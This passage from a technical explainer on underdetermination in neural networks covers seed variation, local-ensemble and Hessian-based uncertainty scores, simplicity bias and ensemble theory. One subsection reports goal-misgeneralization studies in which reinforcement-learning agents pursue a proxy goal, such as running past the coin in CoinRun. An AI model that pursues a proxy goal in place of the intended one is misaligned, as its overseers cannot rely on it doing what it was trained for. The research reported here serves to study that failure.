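| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
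| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-Base, paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Picking the best BERT-Base seed on a validation set barely improves test performance. The top 15% of seeds scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. BERT-Large seeds do differ in quality, because fine-tuning is unstable and some runs turn out much worse than others. Those runs would fail the second step of the protocol, so their differences are not evidence that equally good models disagree.

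Real variation was larger on shifted data. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on several other sets of images. The real standard deviation was 0.071 points on a newly collected set meant to match ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues, who used permutation tests and found real differences on ObjectNet but none on ordinary ImageNet. Noise can't explain their pixelation result. With 50,000 images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed figure was 2.4.

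Jordan's argument changes what a low correlation between ordinary and stress-test scores means. If differences in ordinary scores are mostly luck, they could hardly predict anything. A modeller still can't use the ordinary score to choose a robust run, but a model's real quality on ordinary data may still be related to its robustness.

Jordan's results do not show that individual predictions are determined. In the coin-toss example, the seed decides 20 of the 100 answers, yet average accuracy on new data is the same for every run. Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks also had similar accuracy across runs, but two networks with different seeds disagreed on about 5.2% of the test images.

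Newer studies have found real differences between seeds in some settings and not in others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a program can prove that no small change to an input would alter the prediction. For networks trained on handwritten digits, scores on two separate test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6% across seeds, so seeds that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

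*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report for a benchmark score. The differences the project had been using to compare training recipes were smaller than the differences between two runs of the same recipe.

### Choosing the runs and the tests

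The number of runs should depend on how rare the behaviour of interest is. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, 12 of the 100 models fell into the smaller cluster. If 12% of runs end up there, the chance that none do is 28% with ten runs (0.88¹⁰) and 4% with 25. On a grammar task, Juneja and colleagues found one unusual model among 48. A modeller would need about 140 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare.

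Measuring the spread also takes more than a few runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 35% with five runs, 24% with ten and 10% with fifty. Using few runs also biases Jordan's calculation. With ten runs, the estimate of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is 10% too low on average, so the calculation counts some noise as real variation. Multiplying the estimate by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs, corrects this, provided the variance across runs also uses R − 1 as its divisor.

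If training is long, it may not matter which random choice the modeller varies. After 64 passes through CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, while also changing the data order and the random image alterations gave 0.160. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 eventually led to almost as much disagreement as a new seed. After only four passes, though, changing the starting weights alone gave 0.38 points and changing all three gave 0.45. The choice also mattered in experiments by Apicella and colleagues. Varying everything is therefore safest, unless the aim is to find out which choice matters.

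Changing only the fine-tuning seed keeps the pretrained weights the same, so comparing those runs doesn't show any variation that arose in pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing the learning rate, batch size and similar settings would reveal many more equally good models than changing the seed does. Whether those models count as evidence of underdetermination depends on what the learning specification fixes.

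A permutation test is necessary when the stress test is small, when it compares groups of different sizes, or when the spread is not much larger than noise. The noise is at most roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average accuracy and n is the number of test cases. If the observed standard deviation is several times this limit, as it was for pixelation, no further test is needed.

Physical systems add another source of noise, because the same trained model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared programs that learned from human demonstrations to control a low-cost robot arm. On re-testing, the number of successes in ten attempts changed by 2.0 on average. For one type of program trained on 200 demonstrations, one seed succeeded three times out of ten and another seven times. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would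 arise by chance about 18% of the time. Six days later, the higher-scoring seed succeeded only twice. The evidence for a difference between seeds was stronger with 100 demonstrations, where one seed succeeded six times out of ten and another failed every time, both initially and on re-testing.

Variation between seeds also limits what we can learn from comparing two methods when each has been trained only once. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* adds the two methods' seed variances to the usual sampling variance. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, however large the test set. The paper's simulations of medical-imaging studies suggest that a convincing difference must exceed about 3 points. That threshold may be too strict, because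 the paper estimates seed variation from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so its estimates probably include some of the noise that Jordan's method removes. Averaging ten runs of each method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 1.4 points to about 0.45.

The computing time needed depends mostly on how much of the training the modeller repeats. Juneja and colleagues used about 500 hours of GPU time to fine-tune 100 BERT models on duplicate questions, and about 10 hours for 48 models on the smaller grammar task. Mapping the barriers between all pairs of 100 models took another 114 hours. Stress tests take little computing time by comparison, but someone has to devise them and label the examples. Repeating the pretraining takes far more computing time than fine-tuning, and D'Amour and colleagues did it only five times for BERT.

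## Estimating underdetermination from a single trained model

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, and someone who has only the finished weights and the training data may be unable to do it. Madras and colleagues designed their local-ensemble score for this situation. It estimates how much a prediction changes when the weights of one trained model move slightly in directions that hardly affect the training loss. The slightly altered models make up the "local ensemble", but computing the score doesn't require building them.

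### Curvature of the training loss

Suppose training has reached a minimum at weights θ*. The slope of the loss is zero there, so the effect of a small change Δ depends on the curvature:

L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½·ΔᵀHΔ.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry measures how fast the slope along one weight changes as another weight changes. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it. The loss rises steeply in directions with large eigenvalues, so the training data tightly constrain the weights there. When an eigenvalue is close to zero, the weights can move in that direction with little effect on the loss.

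For the two original house sales, the loss is 5·(w1 + w2 − 2)², and all four second derivatives equal 10. Their matrix has eigenvalue 20 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Starting from zero loss, a step of length 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1, while a step of the same length in the second direction leaves it at zero.

The Hessian of a trained network's loss typically has a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. Dawid and colleagues cite studies of classifiers in which the number of steep directions was roughly the number of classes minus one. A few eigenvalues are usually negative, so training stopped where the loss still curves downwards in some directions.

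### The score and why it measures spread

The prediction gradient g(x) lists how fast the prediction at x changes with each weight. In the house model, it is the input, since raising w1 by one raises the predicted price by the number of bedrooms. A small change Δ in the weights changes the prediction by about g(x)·Δ.

To compute the score, sort the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues and set aside the top m. The others, which should all have low curvature, form the columns of a matrix U. The score is

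E(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖,

the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the low-curvature directions.

In the house model, setting aside the one steep direction leaves the direction (1, −1)/√2. The score is (10 − 10)/√2 = 0 for a house with ten bedrooms and ten bathrooms, (2 − 1)/√2 ≈ 0.71 for one with two bedrooms and one bathroom, and (10 − 1)/√2 ≈ 6.4 for one with ten bedrooms and one bathroom.

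The score is proportional to the spread of predictions across the local ensemble. To prove this, give every weight an independent random change with mean 0 and variance σ², then remove the part of the change that lies in the m steep directions. What remains has covariance σ²·UUᵀ. To first order, the variance of the prediction is therefore

σ²·gᵀUUᵀg = σ²·‖Uᵀg‖² = σ²·E(x)²,

and its standard deviation is σ times the score. With σ = 0.1, the predicted price at (2,1) has a standard deviation of about $7,100, and the price at (10,10) does not vary.

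Earlier, repeatedly training a linear model from random starting weights gave the same factor of 0.71, because the retrained models differ by exactly the kind of random change that the proof assumes. The score therefore predicts the result of retraining for a linear model and approximates it for a network.

Madras and colleagues write their score as a sum of squared components of the gradient when they compare it with other methods. That sum is the square of the score, so at (2,1) it gives 0.5 instead of 0.71. Both rank inputs in the same order, but only the square root is proportional to a standard deviation.

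The altered models usually fit the training data slightly worse than the original. On average, the random changes raise the loss by ½σ² times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. For example, at σ = 0.01, a million directions with eigenvalue 0.001 would add 0.05 to the loss. The size of the changes therefore has to suit the difference in loss allowed between two models that count as equally good.

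### The algorithm and the choice of m

A network with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, far too many to store for most networks. Madras and colleagues avoid writing it down:

1. Find the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues by Lanczos iteration. This method starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by H, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. Compute the prediction gradient at the new input.
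3. Subtract the part of the gradient that lies along each of the m eigenvectors.
4. Take the length of what is left.

Software can multiply a vector by H without constructing H. The first step takes the most computation, but the modeller does it only once and can then score any number of new inputs without their labels.

If m is 0 in the house model, no direction is set aside and the score is the length of the gradient, which is 14.1 at (10,10) and 2.2 at (2,1). This ranks the two houses backwards, because the score includes a direction that the sales determine. If m is 2, both directions are set aside and every house scores 0. In a network, an m that is too low also exaggerates underdetermination, and one that is too high hides it.

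Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m that leaves only flat directions, but they have no automatic way to find it. Trying several values takes little extra computation, because a single run at the largest m also provides the vectors for every smaller m. Dawid and colleagues chose m = 12 for their small network because the scores began to settle there.

For larger networks, memory limits m, the number of eigenvectors. The computer has to hold m vectors of p numbers each, so 3,000 eigenvectors for a network with 1.37 million weights contain about 4.1 billion numbers and take up 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

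### Dividing by curvature

The Laplace approximation starts from the same curvature but treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a variance in each direction equal to one divided by the curvature. The variance of a prediction is then

Σ (ξⱼ·g)²/λⱼ,

where ξⱼ is an eigenvector and λⱼ its eigenvalue. At (2,1) the flat direction contributes 0.5 divided by zero.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number α to every eigenvalue. In Bayesian terms, α is the strength of a prior that keeps the weights near their trained values. The results for the two houses depend heavily on α.

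| α | Laplace variance at (10,10) | Laplace variance at (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 50.2 |

For the two larger values of α, the variance is greater at (10,10), although every exact fit agrees on that price. This is expected because the Laplace approximation treats the sales as noisy, so the sum of the weights is slightly uncertain, and predicting the mansion's price multiplies that uncertainty by ten. But someone using the variance to find underdetermined predictions would rank them differently depending on α.

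The local-ensemble score ignores the m steepest directions and weights all the others equally, so it never divides by a curvature. Madras and colleagues regard the near-zero eigenvalues as the signal to look for, whereas inverse-Hessian methods have to work around them. The disadvantage is a sharp cut-off, because the score ignores the mth steepest direction but counts the next one in full, even if their curvatures are nearly equal.

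### Agreement with retrained networks

To test the score, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks from different seeds on each of four small tabular datasets. For every test input, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 predictions with the networks' average score. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes. The diabetes predictions varied about ten times as much as the others, which the researchers attribute to noisier data.

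These correlations are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method works for a user with one model. They rely on averages of 20 scores, which are less noisy than the single score that user would have. A correlation of 0.50 also leaves three-quarters of the variation in the spread unexplained.

The experiment with sine-curve networks tested how well the score detects inputs outside the two training intervals. Setting aside two eigenvectors was enough for an AUC above 0.9, and setting aside ten worked best. With more than ten, the algorithm began to remove the flat directions that the score depends on.

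Another experiment tests underdetermination more directly. Madras and colleagues added columns to the four datasets, each a weighted average of two existing columns. A network could then fit equally well by relying on the new column or on the original two, just as the house model can rely on bedrooms or bathrooms. In some test rows, they drew the new column's value independently of the original two. Each value was still ordinary on its own, and only the combination was new.

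For every number of added columns, the score separated the broken rows from the intact ones better than three measures of distance to the nearest familiar example. Moderate noise in those columns made little difference. This is the best evidence that the score detects missing constraints and not just unusual inputs, because the researchers created the missing constraint themselves.

Dawid and colleagues independently tested the score on their network for recognising phases of quantum matter. They randomly shuffled the components of some test states to produce inputs unlike any in training. The score was raised for all the shuffled states, but the network's loss, calculated as if its predictions were correct, did not flag some of them. For ordinary states, the score mostly followed the loss. This experiment again concerns unfamiliar inputs, so it is less informative about underdetermination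 than the added columns are.

If the score finds predictions that the data leave open, it should also help identify which new labels would be most useful. Madras and colleagues began with 20 labelled images, two from each of ten classes. In each round they trained a network, scored 500 unlabelled images, and added the ten highest-scoring images, with their labels, to the training set. Using ten eigenvectors to compute the score was enough to reduce errors more than adding ten random images did, on both handwritten digits and clothing, and the advantage grew in later rounds. But they compared the method only with random choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether picking the images with the least confident predictions would have worked as well.

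### Faces with glasses and hats

The score did much worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels each. Madras and colleagues built training sets in which two attributes always matched. In one, every man wore glasses and no woman did. A network trained to label the men could therefore fit the training data equally well using either the face or the glasses.

The networks were wrong on 1% to 6% of new photographs where the attributes still matched, and on 90% to 98% of those where they did not. Random guessing would have been wrong only half the time, so the networks had learned to rely almost entirely on the glasses or the hat.

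The researchers then checked whether the score was higher for the mismatched photographs. They tried both the prediction gradient and the loss gradient. The loss depends on the correct label, which a user wouldn't have, so the researchers calculated a score for each possible label and kept the smaller score. In the table of AUCs below, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the matched photographs tended to score higher.

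| Method | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Distance to nearest image, in pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

The loss version was best at the first task and the prediction version at the last, and these were the only statistically significant improvements over the other methods. Neither version worked on all four tasks, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. Part of the loss version's success also comes from ordinary confidence. Its gradient is the prediction gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the network's output, and its results rose and fell with those of the confidence measure. On the first task it improved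 on plain confidence by only 0.03.

Madras and colleagues suggest some reasons for the uneven results. They could store only 3,000 eigenvectors for a network of 1.37 million weights, and on two of the tasks performance was still rising as they added more. The tasks where the method did worse also had relatively larger negative eigenvalues, so those networks may have been further from a minimum.

The high error rates suggest another possible reason. A network that classifies by the face may need very different weights from one that classifies by the glasses. If so, small changes to a glasses detector would only produce other glasses detectors, and the score would miss the alternative even with perfect eigenvectors.

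### Compressing the eigenvectors

Memory was the main obstacle to using more eigenvectors. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) reduces the memory needed by sketching, which compresses a long vector into a much shorter one while approximately preserving lengths and angles. The sketch randomly flips the signs of the vector's entries, applies a Fourier transform, and keeps a random selection of the results.

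Lanczos iteration can run with only its three most recent vectors in memory, but rounding errors then stop the vectors from being perpendicular. Madras and colleagues fix this by keeping all the vectors and correcting each new one against them. The sketched version compresses each vector as soon as it appears, discards the original, and makes the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end. Miani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, compressing first changes the result only slightly.

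For a network with p weights, storing k eigenvectors takes on the order of p·k numbers. Allowing an error of ε reduces this to about k²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of outputs. With 200 million weights, 1,000 eigenvectors and an error of 0.1, storage falls from 200 billion numbers to roughly 100 million. The computation still needs to hold a few vectors of length p while it runs, so total memory grows with the size of the network.

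Miani and colleagues also replaced the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which they built from the network's Jacobian on the training data. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its flat directions form the null space of that Jacobian.

They tested how well various scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, allowing each method to store three numbers per weight. The table gives some of the AUCs. Retraining an ensemble of the largest network, a Swin transformer, would have taken too long.

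| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Sketched | Local ensemble | Retrained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 weights, digits | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 weights, clothing | Digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 200,000 weights, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 4 million weights, faces | Food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 200 million weights, ImageNet | Volcanoes | 0.83 | 0.80 | – |
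| 200 million weights, ImageNet | Odometers | 0.37 | 0.41 | – |

Sketching usually helped, but the memory limit of three numbers per weight favoured it by leaving room for only three ordinary eigenvectors. Both single-model scores failed badly on the smallest network, where they rated clothing as more familiar than the digits it was trained on. The ImageNet results come from a single trained model.

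A score that detects unfamiliar house numbers better than a retrained ensemble does is not necessarily better at finding underdetermined predictions. The ensemble may fail to detect the house numbers because its members agree about them.

### Sampling equally good networks

The sketched version can estimate the spread of predictions but can't produce the altered networks. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani and colleagues produce them by making the random null-space changes described earlier. The difficult step is removing the part of each random change that would affect the training predictions. Doing this directly means inverting a matrix with a row for every output of every training example.

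Their solution, alternating projections, handles one batch of examples at a time. It removes the part of the change that affects the first batch, then the part that affects the second, and so on. Removing the effect on a later batch can bring back some effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm goes through the batches repeatedly until the change has almost no effect on any of them.

Suppose a house-price model has a third weight for garages, and the two training houses are (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). We start with a random change to the weights, (1, 1, 1). To keep the first house's predicted price fixed, the first entry must be zero, which gives (0, 1, 1). To keep the second house's predicted price fixed, the first two entries must sum to zero, and the nearest such change is (−0.5, 0.5, 1). A second round gives (0, 0.5, 1) and then (−0.25, 0.25, 1). The first two entries halve with each round,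 so the change approaches (0, 0, 1), which affects only the garage weight. Neither training house has a garage, so the data don't constrain that weight.

For an overparameterised network, going through the batches ten times takes about as much computation as ten passes of ordinary training, and memory use grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The Laplace approximation makes predictions vary even on the training examples, a weakness this method avoids.

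Miani and colleagues applied a looser version to a Swin transformer with 28 million weights, trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. This version preserves only the loss on each photograph, so it imposes about a million constraints and leaves at least 27 million free directions. Preserving all 1,000 outputs for each photograph would impose up to a billion constraints and might leave no free directions.

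Averaging over the altered transformers raised the AUC for detecting photographs from another collection only slightly, from 0.751 to 0.756, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6%. The experiment mainly shows that sampling is feasible at this size. The guarantee holds only for small changes to the weights, which may explain the loss of accuracy.

The researchers trained a face network with 4 million weights, leaving out some kinds of face, and tested whether each method could detect them. They allowed 300 stored numbers per weight, a hundred times the earlier limit. The strict version of null-space sampling scored 0.81 for bald people, 0.75 for people with glasses and 0.66 for people with moustaches. The original local ensemble scored slightly lower, at 0.79, 0.73 and 0.63, and the sketched version fell between them. The choice among these methods therefore matters much less when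 there is enough memory. Miani and colleagues leave open how to apply null-space sampling to noisy data, where an exact fit to the training labels is not the goal.

### Noisy labels and scarce data

*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) also uses a linear approximation around one trained network, but estimates how the prediction would change if the training data were different. It calculates two variances. The first assumes labels are equally noisy everywhere, so it is high mainly where training examples are scarce. The second estimates the effect of leaving out each training example in turn, so it is also sensitive to noisy labels in one part of the data.

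To test whether the two can be told apart, Nodet and George randomised the labels of one kind of image and removed another kind from the training set. The ratio of the second variance to the first identified test images of the kind with randomised labels with an AUC of 0.99 on clothing and 0.97 on digits. It was much less useful for identifying the removed kind, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.69. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to clean the labels before collecting more data.

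On CIFAR-10, the researchers used the variances to predict which test images a network would get wrong. The AUCs were 0.85 and 0.86 for a ResNet, compared with 0.88 for an ensemble of ten networks. For a vision transformer, both AUCs were 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the ensemble. The calculation took minutes, while training the ensemble of transformers took hours.

However, the method estimates data uncertainty, not underdetermination. Jiménez and colleagues distinguished this uncertainty from differences between seeds. In the exact formula for the first variance, a direction with curvature f contributes in proportion to f/(f + λ)², where λ is the strength of weight decay, so a direction with zero curvature contributes nothing. At (2,1), the formula therefore omits the direction that leaves the price open. The second variance omits it too, because different prices for the same two houses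 would change the sum of the weights but not their difference.

### Limits of looking near one model

The size of a local-ensemble score has no absolute meaning. If the agency records half-bathrooms instead of bathrooms, the free direction becomes (2, −1)/√5, the house with two bedrooms and one bathroom has the input (2, 2), and its score rises from 0.71 to 0.89. A score of exactly zero stays zero after such a change, but no single threshold for a "high" score works for every model. Rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network can change its scores in the same way without changing any of its predictions.

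The largest network in these experiments is the Swin transformer with 200 million weights, while large language models have billions. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing 3,000 ordinary eigenvectors would take 84 terabytes. Sketching would remove most of that storage, but not the computing time. Multiplying a vector by the Gauss–Newton matrix takes about twice as long as computing a gradient on the same data. If pretraining used each example once, a single exact multiplication would therefore take about twice as much computation as pretraining did, and Lanczos iteration needs one for every eigenvector. Madras and colleagues reduced the computing time by estimating each multiplication from a few small batches (80 photographs in the face experiment), which makes the eigenvectors noisier.

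More memory and faster computers would not help the score detect solutions far from the trained weights. In the earlier one-weight model, y = w²·x1 + w·x2, the loss has a curvature of 8 at both exact fits. The score is 0 for every house once that one steep direction is excluded, even though the two fits predict different prices.

Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't reveal separate minima of this kind, whereas a retrained ensemble can. If the directions the score uses are flat, a high score is good evidence that a prediction is underdetermined, because equally good models nearby give different answers. A low score only rules out disagreement close to the trained weights.

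## What agreement between models does and does not show

Retraining can find solutions that a search near one set of weights would miss, but every run may still give the same answer to a question that the data do not determine. The house model does this when it always starts from (0, 0). The runs share an inductive bias, which is anything that leads a learner to one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. In the house model, the modeller can trace this bias to the starting weights. In a deep network it comes from the architecture, the optimiser and the usual scale of the starting weights, none of which change with a new seed.

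### A preference for simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly, but one is simpler than the rest. A single cut along the simple feature separates the two classes. The classes alternate in bands along a complex feature, so separating five bands takes four cuts.

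Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples tests whether a trained network used that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks retrained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Solutions based on the complex features were therefore available, but training did not produce them while the simple feature was present.

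In an image version, each training example had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify by the digit alone, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs. These networks all put a new image of a 0 above a truck in the car class, although nothing in the training set favours that answer over the truck class.

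Shah and colleagues also tested whether ensembles would improve accuracy. In one dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for half the examples, while each complex feature predicted every label. Each network still relied on the simple feature and scored about 75% on test data. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks did no better, because all the networks were wrong about the same examples. In another dataset, every feature was equally complex, and networks with different random starts relied on different features. Averaging ten of them improved accuracy by about 20%.

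Models trained from different seeds therefore agree when the bias clearly favours one solution, even if many others fit the data, and disagree when it doesn't. Varying more than the seed may not reveal the other solutions either. Shah and colleagues got the same result with three optimisers, four activation functions and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. When training started from a network that had already learned the complex features, the network did keep some reliance on them.

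These datasets are artificial, and features in real data are rarely so easy to separate. But the face classifiers that relied on glasses or hats show that networks can behave similarly with real photographs.

### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. In these levels, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that simply runs right.

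The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across several seeds, so comparing the runs would not have revealed that the training levels fit more than one goal.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it in any position. If an agent trained on varied levels does as well on the original levels as agents trained only on those, then both are equally good solutions to them, even though they behave differently when the coin moves.

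The agents' success rate alone is misleading, because an agent that just runs right will pick up many coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent could have done slightly better because it avoided hazards better. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that baseline implies, so they may not have ignored it completely.

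Both "run right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training levels. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different rules from the same training levels.

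In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually chose the gem, which suggests a shared preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested this in a smaller maze with more than 1,000 agents. Of the first 100, which differed only in their random seed, most had a strong preference for the gem over the red line. But when the line was green, many chose it and others still chose the gem.

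According to the researchers, the agents differed because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green. An agent can therefore learn to detect a yellow line through either colour channel, and which one it uses varies with the seed. Agents that relied on the green channel went to the green line, and those that relied on the red went to the gem. The test with the red line had hidden most of this variation.

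Some behaviours were much rarer. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 512 behaves this way, a modeller needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, worked out what disagreement measures in a random-feature model, the kind of network with a fixed random first layer that D'Amour and colleagues analysed. The model's prediction is

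h(x) = (1/√D) · Σ φ(ωᵢ, x)·θᵢ,

where D is the number of hidden units, ωᵢ holds the random weights of unit i, φ is the unit's output and θᵢ is its trained output weight. When D exceeds the number of training examples, N, training picks the minimum-norm exact fit.

Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many hidden units. If h∞ is that infinitely wide model, the variance across the ensemble at x is therefore

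the average of (h(x) − h∞(x))².

The spread therefore measures how far a model's prediction would typically move if the model became infinitely wide, not how far it could move while the model still fitted the data.

In one special case, the spread does correspond to a Bayesian variance. If the hidden units' outputs follow a joint normal distribution, the ensemble variance is

r²(x) · ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1),

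where r²(x) is the variance that a Bayesian modeller with the matching prior would have at x after seeing the data. The term ‖h∞‖² measures the size of the infinitely wide fit and is the same for every input.

The house example meets these conditions if each hidden unit computes a·x1 + b·x2, with a and b drawn from a standard normal distribution. We can train on the (1,1) house alone, since the other sale adds no information. For the (2,1) house, r² is 0.5 and ‖h∞‖² is 2, so the variance across models is 1/(D − 2).

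| Hidden units | Standard deviation of the (2,1) price across models | Bayesian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $31,600 | $71,000 |
| 102 | $10,000 | $71,000 |
| 10,002 | $1,000 | $71,000 |

The ensemble's variance is therefore only proportional to the Bayesian variance. For a given width, ranking the houses by ensemble spread gives the same order as ranking them by Bayesian variance, with no spread at (10,10). But the size of the ensemble's spread depends on the number of hidden units. Nearly all models with 10,002 units predict a price close to $300,000 for the (2,1) house, even though models that fit the training data exactly can predict any other price.

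With more realistic features, even the ranking can be wrong. The formula requires the unpredictable part of a unit's output at the new input to be independent of its outputs on the training inputs. ReLU units violate this condition because the same few random weights produce all of a unit's outputs. If the inputs have few dimensions, a unit's outputs on the training examples can determine its weights, and therefore its output at any other input.

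Dern and colleagues give a counterexample with one training example and one hidden unit, in which two new inputs have the same Bayesian variance but different ensemble variances. In suitable units of measurement, the hidden unit's output on the training example has size 3 or 4, with equal probability and a random sign. Training sets the output weight to the label divided by this output, so the weight is larger in size when the output has size 3. The unpredictable part of the hidden unit's output is nonzero at the first new input only when the training output has size 3, and at the second only when it has size 4. The larger weight magnifies the variation at the first input, so the ensemble variance there is 16/9 times that at the second. In simulations with 200 ReLU units and six training points, the ensemble variance also differed substantially from the Bayesian variance.

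The theorem is exact only without weight decay, but when weight decay is small, the discrepancy grows at most in proportion to it. It is less certain how well the result describes ordinary networks, which also train their hidden layers. When Dern and colleagues trained three-layer networks to predict Californian house prices, an ensemble and a single larger network with the same total number of parameters had similar errors. But two large ensembles resembled each other more than two large single networks did, which the theory does not predict. The researchers suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but did not test this.

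### Averaging and network size

Averaging predictions can hide disagreement between networks. If one network gives a 100% probability that a photograph shows a cat and another gives a 100% probability that it shows a dog, their average prediction is 50% for each. A second pair split the same way has the same average, so the two pairs agree perfectly even though the networks within each pair disagree.

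Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied this effect by dividing networks into groups, averaging each group's predictions, and measuring how much the averages disagreed. In one experiment, the networks learned a sine curve from four noisy points. As the groups grew from one network to 64, the disagreement shrank, even far from the training points. Groups of decision trees behaved similarly, so the effect doesn't depend on how neural networks learn.

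Kirsch also divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen in training, and their disagreement was modestly worse at distinguishing these photographs from familiar images.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller networks inside it, so that widening it would have the same effect as adding networks to an ensemble. He tested this by training ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, at widths up to 128 times the smallest. The table shows how well disagreement within an ensemble distinguished images of clothing from digits, and how much higher the average disagreement was on clothing.

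| Relative width | AUC for detecting clothing | Extra disagreement on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.169 |
| 8 | 0.842 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 0.847 | 0.099 |
| 128 | 0.848 | 0.100 |

Detection improved slightly, even though the extra disagreement fell by almost half. The clothing images still ranked above most of the digits, but all the scores had moved closer to zero, so a modeller who chose a warning threshold using narrow networks would need a new one for wide networks. Widening the networks does not always improve detection. Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which wider networks of this kind became significantly worse at detection after training on CIFAR-10.

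Kirsch then looked for smaller networks inside a single wide one. He trained ten masks, each of which kept some of the network's weights and removed the others. The resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This is consistent with his hypothesis but is fairly weak evidence for it, because the procedure rewarded the masks for being different. Kirsch says the result doesn't prove that internal averaging causes the loss of disagreement in wide networks.

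### Language models from different seeds

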